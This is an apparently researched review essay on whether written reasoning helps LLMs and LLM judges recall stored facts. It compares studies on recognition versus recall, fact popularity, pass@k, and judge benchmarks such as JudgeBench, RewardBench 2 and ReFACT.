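In Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Ma and Hewitt let a model reason in writing and rewarded only its final answer. The model also improved on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on the lenient measure. Its reasoning didn't become obviously better. For example, one question asked which writer's early works appeared as "Plain Tales From The Hills". Before training, the model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid". Afterwards, it answered "Rudyard Kipling" with almost no reasoning.

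### Recognizing an answer

A judge only has to check the candidate answer, not produce its own. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how much easier checking is than recalling by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. As training progressed, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. The score for the second task gave equal weight to accepting correct cures and rejecting wrong ones.

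The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. So there is a stage at which a model can judge an answer it couldn't have given. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap for questions that reverse the order in which a text presents a fact. Models handled these questions well in multiple-choice form but often couldn't answer them without the options.

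Verification can also fail when a fact changes. Davidson and colleagues next changed the training text to give the disease a new cure. The models began to name the new cure, but they still accepted the old one when asked about it. A judge like this would reward an outdated answer even if it would have given the current one itself.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produce and recognize answers. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled up to 1,000 different answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored each answer by the probability that the model would generate it, and again by the probability that the model would output "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The second score was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones for every model and type of question.

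Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. It gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. When asked to check candidates, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.980 probability of being correct, so as a pairwise judge it would have had no basis for choosing between them.

The model nevertheless contained the information needed to separate them. A simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on its internal activations ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. In 9% of questions across the three models, the classifier put the correct answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary judge reports its verdict in words or token probabilities, so it may not be able to use this information. When Gekhman and colleagues asked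 models to write numerical scores in early tests, including on the 1-to-10 scale common among generative judges, the results were poor.

These experiments mainly measured the gap between recognizing and producing an answer, so they give only indirect evidence of how much reasoning helps a judge recall facts. Calderon and colleagues ran their multiple-choice questions with reasoning on and off, but they analyzed its benefit only on questions without answer options. Davidson and colleagues told their open models to reason before every answer. They also varied the amount of reasoning in commercial models, and the gap appeared in all of them. *Inside-Out* measured the probability of "True" directly.

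Reasoning probably helps judges recall facts less than it helps answerers, because a judge may immediately recognize a name that an answerer would need several sentences to retrieve. When recognition alone doesn't favor one candidate, as with the B58, reasoning could still help the judge recall a fact that distinguishes them, such as that the B58 in question is a bus.

A wrong candidate answer, however, may prompt the judge to recall true but irrelevant facts, such as details of Schmidhuber's career. The priming experiments didn't test this, because their models started from the question alone. The benefit of extra computation seems more likely to carry over to judging, since it doesn't depend on which facts the model writes down.

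### One verdict, not a hundred attempts

Much of the evidence that reasoning helps models recall otherwise inaccessible facts comes from pass@k at large $k$, which measures the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. But a judge that is right only once in 100 attempts is unreliable. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of recalling a particular fact from 0.1% to 3% per attempt (invented figures). Pass@100 rises from about 10% to 95%, but the chance of recalling the fact in a single attempt rises by only 2.9 percentage points.

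Pass@k also makes little sense for verdicts, because it counts any correct attempt as a success even if there is no way to tell which attempt is correct. A judge that accepts or rejects by tossing a coin will give the right verdict at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't recover the correct answer when the model rarely produces it. Yang and colleagues tried voting over 32 direct answers from their untrained models, and it helped little. In *Inside-Out*, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 1,000 samples contained one would have raised this to 44.3%, but choosing with the activation-based classifier raised it only to 23.7%. A reward model's job is to pick out the correct answer, so a higher pass@k in the answering model doesn't establish that a judge will be more accurate.

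Pass@1 is therefore a better indicator of how much reasoning might improve a single critique. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning raised pass@1 by roughly 7 points on SimpleQA Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions, again on slightly different sets of questions. These figures still measure the model's answers to questions rather than its verdicts on claims.

### Why longer reasoning adds little

Zhao, Hooi and Ng found across 14 models that lengthening the reasoning didn't consistently improve factual accuracy. This doesn't contradict the gains from switching reasoning on, because those gains come from comparing no reasoning with some, while this study compared some reasoning with more.

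Ma and Hewitt's results show that even short reasoning can improve recall. Forcing three open models to leave their reasoning empty lowered recall by an average of 6.9 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-OSS-20B's recall on TriviaQA fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, although when allowed to reason, it used only 94 tokens on average. Part of that drop may come from forcing the model into a format it wasn't trained for, which is less of a concern with the hybrid models in *Thinking to Recall*. When reasoning was already on, adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised recall by just 0.8 points on average. Reinforcement learning raised TriviaQA recall by nearly ten points, and the average trace afterward was still only 107 tokens long.

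Both mechanisms would produce such a curve. A model that has useful cues can often write them in a few sentences, as the short fact lists showed on EntityQuestions. After that, it has less left to recall, and each new claim it writes may be false. Extra computation also stops helping at some point, since even filler, which makes no claims, eventually lowered performance.

A short critique may therefore provide most of the available recall benefit when a judge checks a simple fact. But no single length is best. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept gaining from filler up to about 2,000 tokens, roughly twenty times the length of GPT-OSS-20B's average trace.

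## How the gain depends on how well known the fact is

Reasoning can help a judge recall a fact only if the judge has stored it and wouldn't have recalled it anyway. A model doesn't need a critique to name the capital of France. A fact that barely appears in the training text may be absent from the weights, and then no critique can recover it. The gain should be largest between these extremes, for facts that appeared a few times in the training text but that the model can't easily recall.

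### Measuring how well known a fact is

For a model, a fact is well known if its training text mentioned it often. Developers of leading models rarely release that text, so researchers use substitutes, most often Wikipedia page views. Calderon and colleagues took each of their facts from a Wikipedia page and counted visits to that page between February 2023 and June 2025. They then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with those from the most-viewed fifth.

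Another substitute is the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. A statement links a subject to a value, for example Virginia Raggi to the office of mayor of Rome. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, counted statements for 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. After excluding subjects with fewer than 10 statements, they found that 62% of the rest had fewer than 20 and only 5% had 50 or more.

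Both counts describe a subject, but a judge has to check a particular fact about it, and even famous people's biographies contain obscure facts. Schmidhuber's page presumably gets far more visits than a list of Rosenblatt Award winners, so a researcher who sorted claims by the person they name would classify the false answer as well known, although the fact that refutes it is obscure. Page views also measure readers' interest, which may not match the amount of text about a subject. Calderon and colleagues call page views a reasonable but imperfect proxy and expect a more direct measure to show stronger trends.

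Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, came closer to a direct measure by counting documents. They searched web text that a standard quality filter would discard, looking for facts on which sources disagree. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. For each of 1,094 such questions, they counted the documents behind each answer and tested 32 models without tools. When the number of documents supporting the rarer answer was one standard deviation higher, models gave both answers about 15 percentage points more often. When the number supporting the more common answer was one standard deviation higher, models failed outright about 10 points less often.

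Mother Teresa is extremely famous, but one version of her birth date is rare, and page-view counts don't measure that rarity. Document counts are also imperfect, because the text that Pan and colleagues searched isn't the training data of the models they tested, and developers often train a model on some sources, such as Wikipedia, several times.

### What models store and what they recall

The most detailed results by popularity come from WikiProfile, the benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built. For each of its 2,150 facts, it has the two storage tests, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Of the four knowledge questions about this fact, two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band.

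Calderon and colleagues had 13 models answer every question eight times, with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro stored 98.1% of the facts but passed all four knowledge questions on only 72.4%. For GPT-5 the figures were 95.3% and 61.8%.

They give the fullest breakdown by page views for Gemini-3-Pro. Converted from percentages into counts per 1,000 facts, it looks like this:

| Out of 1,000 facts | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
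|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 55 | 5 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 598 | 842 |
| Recalled only with reasoning | 190 | 112 |
| Stored but not recalled either way | 157 | 41 |

The model had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but it recalled far fewer of them. With reasoning off, 347 of every 1,000 facts in the least-viewed fifth were stored but not recalled, compared with 153 in the most-viewed fifth. Reasoning recovered about 55% of these unrecalled facts in the least-viewed fifth and 73% in the most-viewed. Rare facts were harder to recover, but so many more of them were unrecalled that reasoning still helped more on rare facts overall.

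These gains slightly overestimate the effect of switching reasoning on, because they count facts that the model knew only with reasoning but don't subtract facts that it knew without reasoning and lost with it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that such losses occur.

They also show that reasoning mostly helps with facts the model has stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled, but less than 20% of those that had failed the storage test. This fits the view that reasoning mainly helps recall, although they note that a model missing a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

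Reasoning narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts in eight of the 13 models. The exceptions were GPT-4.1-mini and the four Gemma3 models, which reason only because the prompt tells them to. With reasoning, the Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters were more likely to give at least one correct response out of eight, but less likely to be right nearly every time. A judge that writes a single critique needs this consistency. The models trained to reason improved on both measures, but they also differ from Gemma3 in size and training data, so the reasoning training may not be the cause.

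### Why reversed questions are easier to verify

Popularity and the order of the question both affect how reliably models recall a stored fact. A typical article on the band Oasis names the band first and then says that it played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models are less reliable on questions that reverse that order, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", than on questions that follow it, such as "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" With reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74% when they reversed it. Reasoning added 12 points to the first figure and 19 to the second, which narrowed the gap to 2 points.

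Calderon and colleagues found no such disadvantage with multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on ordinary ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models hold the connection in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one.

They don't rule out a simpler explanation. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from the name and check whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. It read the fact in that order, so it may never need the reverse connection.

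The two explanations have the same consequence for a judge, because a candidate answer always supplies a name to start from. A biography of Michio Sugeno would name him before mentioning the award. A model that learned the fact from that biography might fail to answer "Who received the award in 2010?" but correctly check the candidate answer "Sugeno".

Multiple choice is still easier than most judging, because exactly one of the four options is right and a model can sometimes rule out the wrong ones. Two of the wrong options for Love and Money's bassist are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, the band's guitarist and drummer, so a model could eliminate both without having heard of Paterson. A judge that sees only one answer has no guarantee that it is right.

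### Checking claims about obscure subjects

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to single-answer judging. A model reads one statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and assesses whether it is true without a search tool or document. The paper tests 18 methods on three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-4-mini.

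In the written method, the model sees ten worked examples, gives a brief explanation, then answers TRUE or FALSE. Most of the other methods read a signal from inside the model. INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues developed, trains simple classifiers on the activations in the model's middle layers and combines their outputs. The table compares the two methods on all nine datasets and adds written verdicts from the much larger GPT-4.1.

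| Dataset | Content | Claims | Llama, written | Llama, INTRA | GPT-4.1, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Subjects of varying popularity | 5,494 | 72.8 | 89.3 | 84.7 |
| WildHallucinations | Obscure subjects not covered by Wikipedia | 36,427 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| UHead | Popular Wikipedia subjects | 921 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 87.0 |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims checked by people | 349 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
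| X-Fact | Claims in 25 languages | 1,131 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Cities | The country a city is in | 1,496 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Companies | Facts about well-known companies | 1,200 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Common Claims | Statements by an early GPT-3 model | 4,450 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 80.3 |
| CounterFact | True template sentences and altered versions | 1,200 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 90.8 |

The scores are ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50. When a method outputs only TRUE or FALSE and ties count as half, its score is the average of the percentage of true claims it accepts and the percentage of false claims it rejects. Llama's 73.8 on WildHallucinations therefore means that its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to about 52%, compared with 100% for guessing.

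So even an 8-billion-parameter model has some information about claims on obscure subjects, though part of it may come from the wording of the claims rather than stored facts. GPT-4.1 did better on the popular subjects in UHead (87.0) than on the obscure ones in WildHallucinations (81.8), while Llama did about equally well on both. But different models wrote the claims in the two datasets, so popularity may not explain either result.

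Internal signals score higher than written verdicts in the overall averages, 77.7 to 74.7 for Llama and 73.3 to 72.0 across the three small models. But Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA, the internal-signal method, on other PopQA claims, and most of its lead comes from that dataset. On the remaining datasets, which it was not trained on, INTRA beats written verdicts only for Llama, 76.2 to 74.9. It scores lower for Ministral, 71.1 to 73.0, and for Phi-4-mini, 67.6 to 70.0. Its main advantage on these datasets is speed, as it takes about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.25 for a written verdict.

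PopQA records page views for each subject, so methods can also be compared by popularity. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the claims into five popularity groups. INTRA came first in all five, as expected, since it was trained on this dataset. Written verdicts compared most favorably with the other methods on the rarest subjects (popularity scores of 0 to 100) and lost this advantage as popularity rose. Methods that treat improbable sentences as suspect failed on the rarest subjects, perhaps because a model assigns low probability to almost any sentence about an unfamiliar name, true or false.

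Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) compare famous and obscure subjects more directly in *CoLoTa*. Half of their 3,300 items are claims to verify. They took claims from an older dataset, most of them about famous subjects, and replaced the subjects with obscure ones that have similar properties. One new claim is that María Subíes Forcada's home country was among the Allied powers. Any large model can name the Allies, but verifying this claim also requires recalling where Subíes Forcada came from.

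Five models from 2024 or earlier judged both versions, always with written reasoning. These are the results when the prompt included two worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, obscure claims | Share of obscure claims answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 93% | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 96% |
| Gemini-1.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 59% | 84% |
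| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 47% | 65% |

Llama declined to answer 35% of the obscure claims, and the accuracy figures appear to count those as wrong, which would explain why its 47% accuracy is below chance. Dividing accuracy by the share of claims answered gives 72% for Llama, and between 70% and 75% for all five models. On this reading, the weaker models were about as reliable as o1 when they gave a verdict, and differed mainly in how often they gave one.

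Toroghi and colleagues also checked two models' written reasoning by hand. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged claims with the same two-example prompt, Wikidata supported 78% of the facts it stated about the original subjects and 58% of those it stated about the obscure ones. Its scores for valid reasoning were nearly the same, at 93% and 92%, so it was still drawing valid conclusions, but more often from false premises. By contrast, when o1 answered questions without worked examples, its score for valid reasoning fell from 100% on the original subjects to 83% on the obscure ones.

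Popularity alone can't explain these drops. Toroghi and colleagues made some items harder by adding a step, such as naming a person born in a city instead of the city itself. The original claims had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

### When popular subjects bring more errors

Giordano and Razniewski found that only some models make more reliable statements about better-known subjects. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, then checked the statements against its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model mentioned. To test the effect of popularity, they used 200 subjects in each of three groups.

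| Wikidata statements about the subject | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 69.0% | 34.0% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 64.2% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 36.8% |
| 50 or more | 62.2% | 47.2% | 48.0% | 47.2% |

Both models covered more of the facts about popular subjects, but GPT-5.4's precision fell by about 7 points while DeepSeek's rose by about 11. Each figure is based on 500 sampled statements, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either change. A third model, Llama 4 Scout, showed no clear trend.

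GPT-5.4's decline may come from listing more minor facts about famous subjects. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as five or ten for others. With a famous subject, a model soon runs out of well-known facts and turns to minor ones, which it may recall less reliably. With an obscure subject, a cautious model can give only the few facts it has high confidence in.

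GPT-5.4 seems more cautious than DeepSeek. In a separate test with 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made up 213 statements about 22 of them, while DeepSeek made up 1,944 about 43. DeepSeek's low precision on obscure subjects could therefore reflect a greater tendency to guess as much as a lack of knowledge.

Precision is an imperfect measure of truth, because a correct statement counts against the model if the collected documents don't mention it. GPT-5.4's high precision on obscure subjects also doesn't imply that it would reliably judge claims about them, because a judge usually has to rule on whichever claim the answerer made instead of choosing which facts to state.

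### A curve with a hump

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the gain from reasoning could rise and then fall as facts become more obscure. Suppose that half of the answers a judge sees are correct. The judge always gives the right verdict if it recalls the fact and tosses a coin if it doesn't. A share $s$ of the facts is stored but unrecalled, and reasoning recovers 60% of them. Each recovered fact raises the chance of a right verdict from 50% to 100%, so the gain in accuracy is

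$$0.6 \times s \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.3s$$

| Facts (invented figures) | Recalled at once | Stored but unrecalled ($s$) | Absent | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 4% | 1% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 1.2 points |
| Middling | 60% | 25% | 15% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| Obscure | 10% | 10% | 80% | 55% | 58% | 3 points |

The gain is small for famous facts because the judge already recalls nearly all of them, and small for obscure facts because it has stored few of them.

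Reasoning can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. If this happens to a share $h$ of all verdicts, the net gain is $0.3s - h$. If $h$ is 2% for every kind of fact, the gains become −0.8, 5.5 and 1 percentage points. Reasoning would then help only where more than about 7% of facts are stored but not recalled.

There is good evidence that reasoning helps more with less famous facts than with famous ones, at least for answering questions. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped Gemini-3-Pro recover 112 of every 1,000 popular facts and 190 of every 1,000 rare ones. If the model were the coin-tossing judge in the example, these recoveries would add 5.6 and 9.5 points of accuracy. Those figures are probably too high, because a fact counts as unrecalled if the model fails even one of the four questions about it, and a judge might need only a question that the model passed.

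WikiProfile doesn't include facts obscure enough to show the gain falling. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts even in the least-viewed fifth, and Calderon and colleagues picked facts that models were likely to have stored.

Smaller models give indirect evidence about little-known facts, because they have stored fewer of the same facts. With reasoning off, the share of facts that were stored but not recalled was about 14% for Gemma3-1B, 40% for Gemma3-12B and 26% for Gemini-3-Pro. Gemma3-1B had stored too few facts for the share to be large, and Gemini-3-Pro already recalled most of what it had stored.

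Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their rarer facts. Reasoning raised by 14 points the share of questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave both documented answers. The share rose by 0.7 to 4.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, and fell by about half a point, only a handful of questions, for those with 2 and 4 billion. Both comparisons vary the model rather than the popularity of the fact, so they make a fall in the gain plausible but don't measure it.

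The studies by Vazhentsev and colleagues and by Toroghi and colleagues didn't test how a judge's gain from explaining its verdict depends on how well known the fact is. They always had the model explain its written verdict, so their results show how accurate such judges are on obscure claims, but not how much of that accuracy comes from the explanation.

A judge's curve could also have a different shape. A judge that recognizes answers it couldn't have produced does better than chance on facts it has stored but doesn't recall, so it has less to gain from reasoning. If such recognition works best for moderately known facts, the peak would move toward more obscure ones. The share of spoiled verdicts probably varies too. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning contained more false facts when the subjects were obscure, so the loss may be greatest where there is little to recover. Reasoning could therefore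 make a judge less accurate on the most obscure claims.

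## What happens to judge accuracy when reasoning is switched on

Most of the gains described so far come from models that answer questions. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues tested models that judge answers. They gave Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters the same pairs of answers with reasoning off and with reasoning on. Like the hybrid models in *Thinking to Recall*, each judge has the same stored facts in both modes.

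### Large gains in mathematics, small ones in knowledge

The test used the benchmarks JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. For each item, the judge compared two responses, and its verdict counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's label. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. In knowledge and safety, the gains were small and accuracy sometimes fell.

Results that pool all kinds of task look much better for reasoning:

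| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens used with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | About 19 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | About 6 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | About 6 times as many |

A judge's average accuracy could rise this much without any improvement on factual questions, so these averages alone don't justify switching reasoning on for every task.

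"Reasoning off" is also a slightly misleading label, because the prompt still asks the judge for "a short explanation" before its verdict. With reasoning on, the prompt asks for "an explanation", and the judge also writes a long reasoning trace. The experiment therefore compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Ma and Hewitt found that models get much of the recall benefit from reasoning that averages only about 100 tokens, so a short explanation may already provide that benefit. If it does, switching reasoning on would produce a larger gain for a judge that otherwise gave only a letter.

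JudgeBench has 308 knowledge items, too few to reliably detect a small change in accuracy. If turning reasoning on changed whether the judge was right on a fifth of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 5 percentage points. A true gain of 3 points could then show up as a small loss.

### Iron oxide and a tuning fork

Zhang and colleagues also read individual verdicts to see where reasoning helped. One mathematics item requires finding how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred a response that miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, the judge did the calculation itself, got $7 + 1 = 8$, and chose the correct response.

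In another item, from a fourth benchmark called RM-Bench, one response attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge correctly chose iron oxide in both modes. The longer reasoning made no difference because the judge had already learned the fact.

On a medical question from JudgeBench, reasoning changed the judge's verdict from right to wrong. With reasoning off, the judge chose the response labelled as better, which answered D. With reasoning on, it focused on the use of a 128 Hz tuning fork to test vibration sense, decided that the answer should be I, and chose the other response. Zhang and colleagues classify cases like this as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations.

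The short explanation wasn't much better, though. It described options D, G and I as all correct, and justified the verdict by saying the winning response was more detailed and committed to a single answer. Those reasons would have supported a detailed response that committed to G just as well. The judge doesn't seem to have identified D as the correct option, so reasoning may have replaced a lucky verdict. The verdict might also have changed by chance, since the judges sampled their text with some randomness.

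Judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons 19 models gave for their verdicts with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini matched the experts' reasons almost 50% less. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models chose the right response. The experts had listed four reasons, including that the other response was too long and never named the game. o3's reasons matched three of the four, while o3-mini praised the emojis and clear labels and matched none. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

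Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge's correct verdict on a factual claim was based on recall or on how the claim was presented. Reasoning could replace a stylistic preference with recall on some items and cause errors on others, with little effect on overall accuracy.

### What the knowledge items measure

Half of JudgeBench's 620 items test knowledge, using college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options from 14 disciplines, including physics, chemistry and law. Some questions ask for a fact, such as which element has a given property. Others, such as finding the pH of a solution, require the judge to recall a formula and calculate. A single knowledge score combines both kinds, so reasoning could raise the average slightly by helping with the calculations, even if it did nothing for the facts or made verdicts on them worse.

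The facts are also mostly the kind found in textbooks, so a judge that does well on them may still have stored nothing about more obscure ones, such as who won a minor engineering award.

RewardBench covers mathematics, coding, chat and safety, but has no factual category. RewardBench 2 has a factuality category of 475 items, which makes it the closest of the three to the problem of checking a claim from memory, although its labels came from language models.

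For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took questions that people had asked chatbots and collected ordinary responses from a range of models, along with responses from models given a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Each item combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded items where its choice differed from GPT-4o's, which removed about 30% of them. People verified every item in the mathematics section but only spot-checked these.

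This procedure favours facts that both models have learned. Suppose that the two always agree on those facts, and that Claude picks one of the four at random for the rest. They would then disagree on three quarters of the unlearned facts. A discard rate of 30% would mean that 40% of the original items were unlearned, but only about 14% of the surviving ones. The labels for that 14% would be matching guesses. The real models won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the filter must still remove many of the obscure facts on which a judge most needs help. Where both models make the same factual error, a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

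More than half of the items use induced errors, and a response written to be subtly wrong may have some quality that a judge can learn to recognize even if it lacks the relevant facts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble when all the wrong responses were ordinary ones.

One result shows how much a judge's score depends on the prompt. The researchers discarded every item on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the label, yet it scored only 73.3% when they tested it as a judge on the same section. They prompted each generative judge in two ways, to choose the best of four responses or to rate each from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. Neither is the same as asking which response is most accurate, and ratings often produce ties. The change of prompt apparently made Claude miss about a quarter of the items, a far larger effect than reasoning could plausibly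 have on recall.

### Judges trained to reason

Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose models that had not been trained specifically as judges, and such training might teach a judge to use its reasoning better. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning reward models of three sizes and tested them on RM-Bench, the source of the Mars question. The scores below are percentages, and the last row gives the highest score in each column among the 12 scalar reward models they listed.

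| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 7B | 66.9 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 92.9 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 75.3 | 75.6 | 60.9 | 93.3 |
| Reasoning, 32B | 75.6 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 94.2 |
| Best scalar score | 71.3 | 71.4 | 59.4 | 95.7 |

The 32B model beat the best scalar score by 8.6 points in mathematics and 4.3 in chat. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added 4.4 points in mathematics but only 0.3 in chat. The Qwen3 experiment showed a similar pattern. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the scalar models differ in size, training data and underlying model, and chat covers much more than facts.

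Comparisons between types of judge can be even harder to interpret. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on long responses. Its question-answering section uses questions from Quora, with labels from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reasoning section uses mathematics problems with verified answers. The table shows four judges' results alongside their scores on RewardBench 2.

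| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2, factuality | RewardBench 2, mathematics | Long-form, question answering | Long-form, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 67.4 | 85.2 | 58.0 | 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 82.7 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 77.6 | 85.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Scalar | 81.3 | 69.9 | 59.7 | 72.3 |

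Huang and colleagues credit written reasoning for the generative judges' lead in mathematics. On the Quora questions, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a scalar judge, leads even though it almost certainly stores fewer facts than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4. It may have learned the preferences of the models that produced the labels, or cues such as length. The preferred responses to these questions average 1,463 tokens and the rejected ones 1,013. Apart from Skywork's models, the top scalar judges do about as well on these questions as the generative ones.

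The best evidence that written reasoning helps outside mathematics comes from *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares four kinds of reward model trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. Two were scalar and two generative, and one of each type judged whole answers while the other judged every step. Each model had to pick the best of many answers that another model had written to new questions. The generative model that judged whole answers did best overall and improved results in every subject, including law and history.

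The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small gains on knowledge in the Qwen3 experiment. Lee and colleagues compared a judge that writes critiques with one that only outputs a number, while the Qwen3 judge wrote an explanation even with reasoning off. Lee and colleagues' generative model also averaged over ten critiques for each answer, which reduces random errors.

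The judge's training data may have helped too. QwQ-32B, a model more than twice the size of the largest judge, wrote the example critiques, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the answer key. The judge could therefore learn rules and facts from these critiques, while the scalar model that judged whole answers learned only from labels of right and wrong.

The questions often leave room for reasoning. In one law question, a shopper sees that a display case is about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. According to the candidate answer, she had no duty to act. The example critique recalls that Good Samaritan laws protect people who help and that common law traditionally imposes no duty to rescue. It then applies these rules to the case, noting that the two shoppers had no special relationship. A judge that has learned the general rules can work out the verdict from them.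 Lee and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to open-ended responses.

### Spotting errors in scientific answers

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with better labels for factual errors. The researchers took highly rated answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum and had a language model introduce one false claim into each. For example, the model changed "DNA" to "RNA" in an answer about ageing that said cells sometimes miscopy DNA. People then checked whether each altered answer was coherent, plausible and wrong, and only 57% or 58% passed. The final set has 1,001 pairs.

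In the single-answer test, the judge labels one answer as containing a factual error or not. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were both right 67% of the time. GPT-4o accepted about a third of the altered answers and rejected about a third of the originals. Llama accepted only 10% of the altered answers but rejected about 55% of the originals. Rewards based on Llama's judgments would therefore rarely favor false claims, but they would often penalize sound answers.

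Comparing the two versions should be easier than judging a single answer, because they differ in only one place. Under a standard model in which a judge forms a noisy impression of each answer and picks the worse one, 67% accuracy on single answers should rise to about 73% on pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy instead fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

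The drop in F1 probably exaggerates the loss. In the paired test, GPT-4o's precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.59, which would give an F1 of 0.65. The reported 0.53 must therefore be an average of separate F1 scores for the two positions, and an average that low suggests that GPT-4o strongly favoured one position. For example, a judge that found the error 97% of the time in one position and 22% in the other would have almost exactly GPT-4o's figures. Gemma-3-12B's F1 was also lower on pairs, although its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. The results are a reason for caution about pairwise judging, but they don't show that comparison makes it harder to recall a fact.

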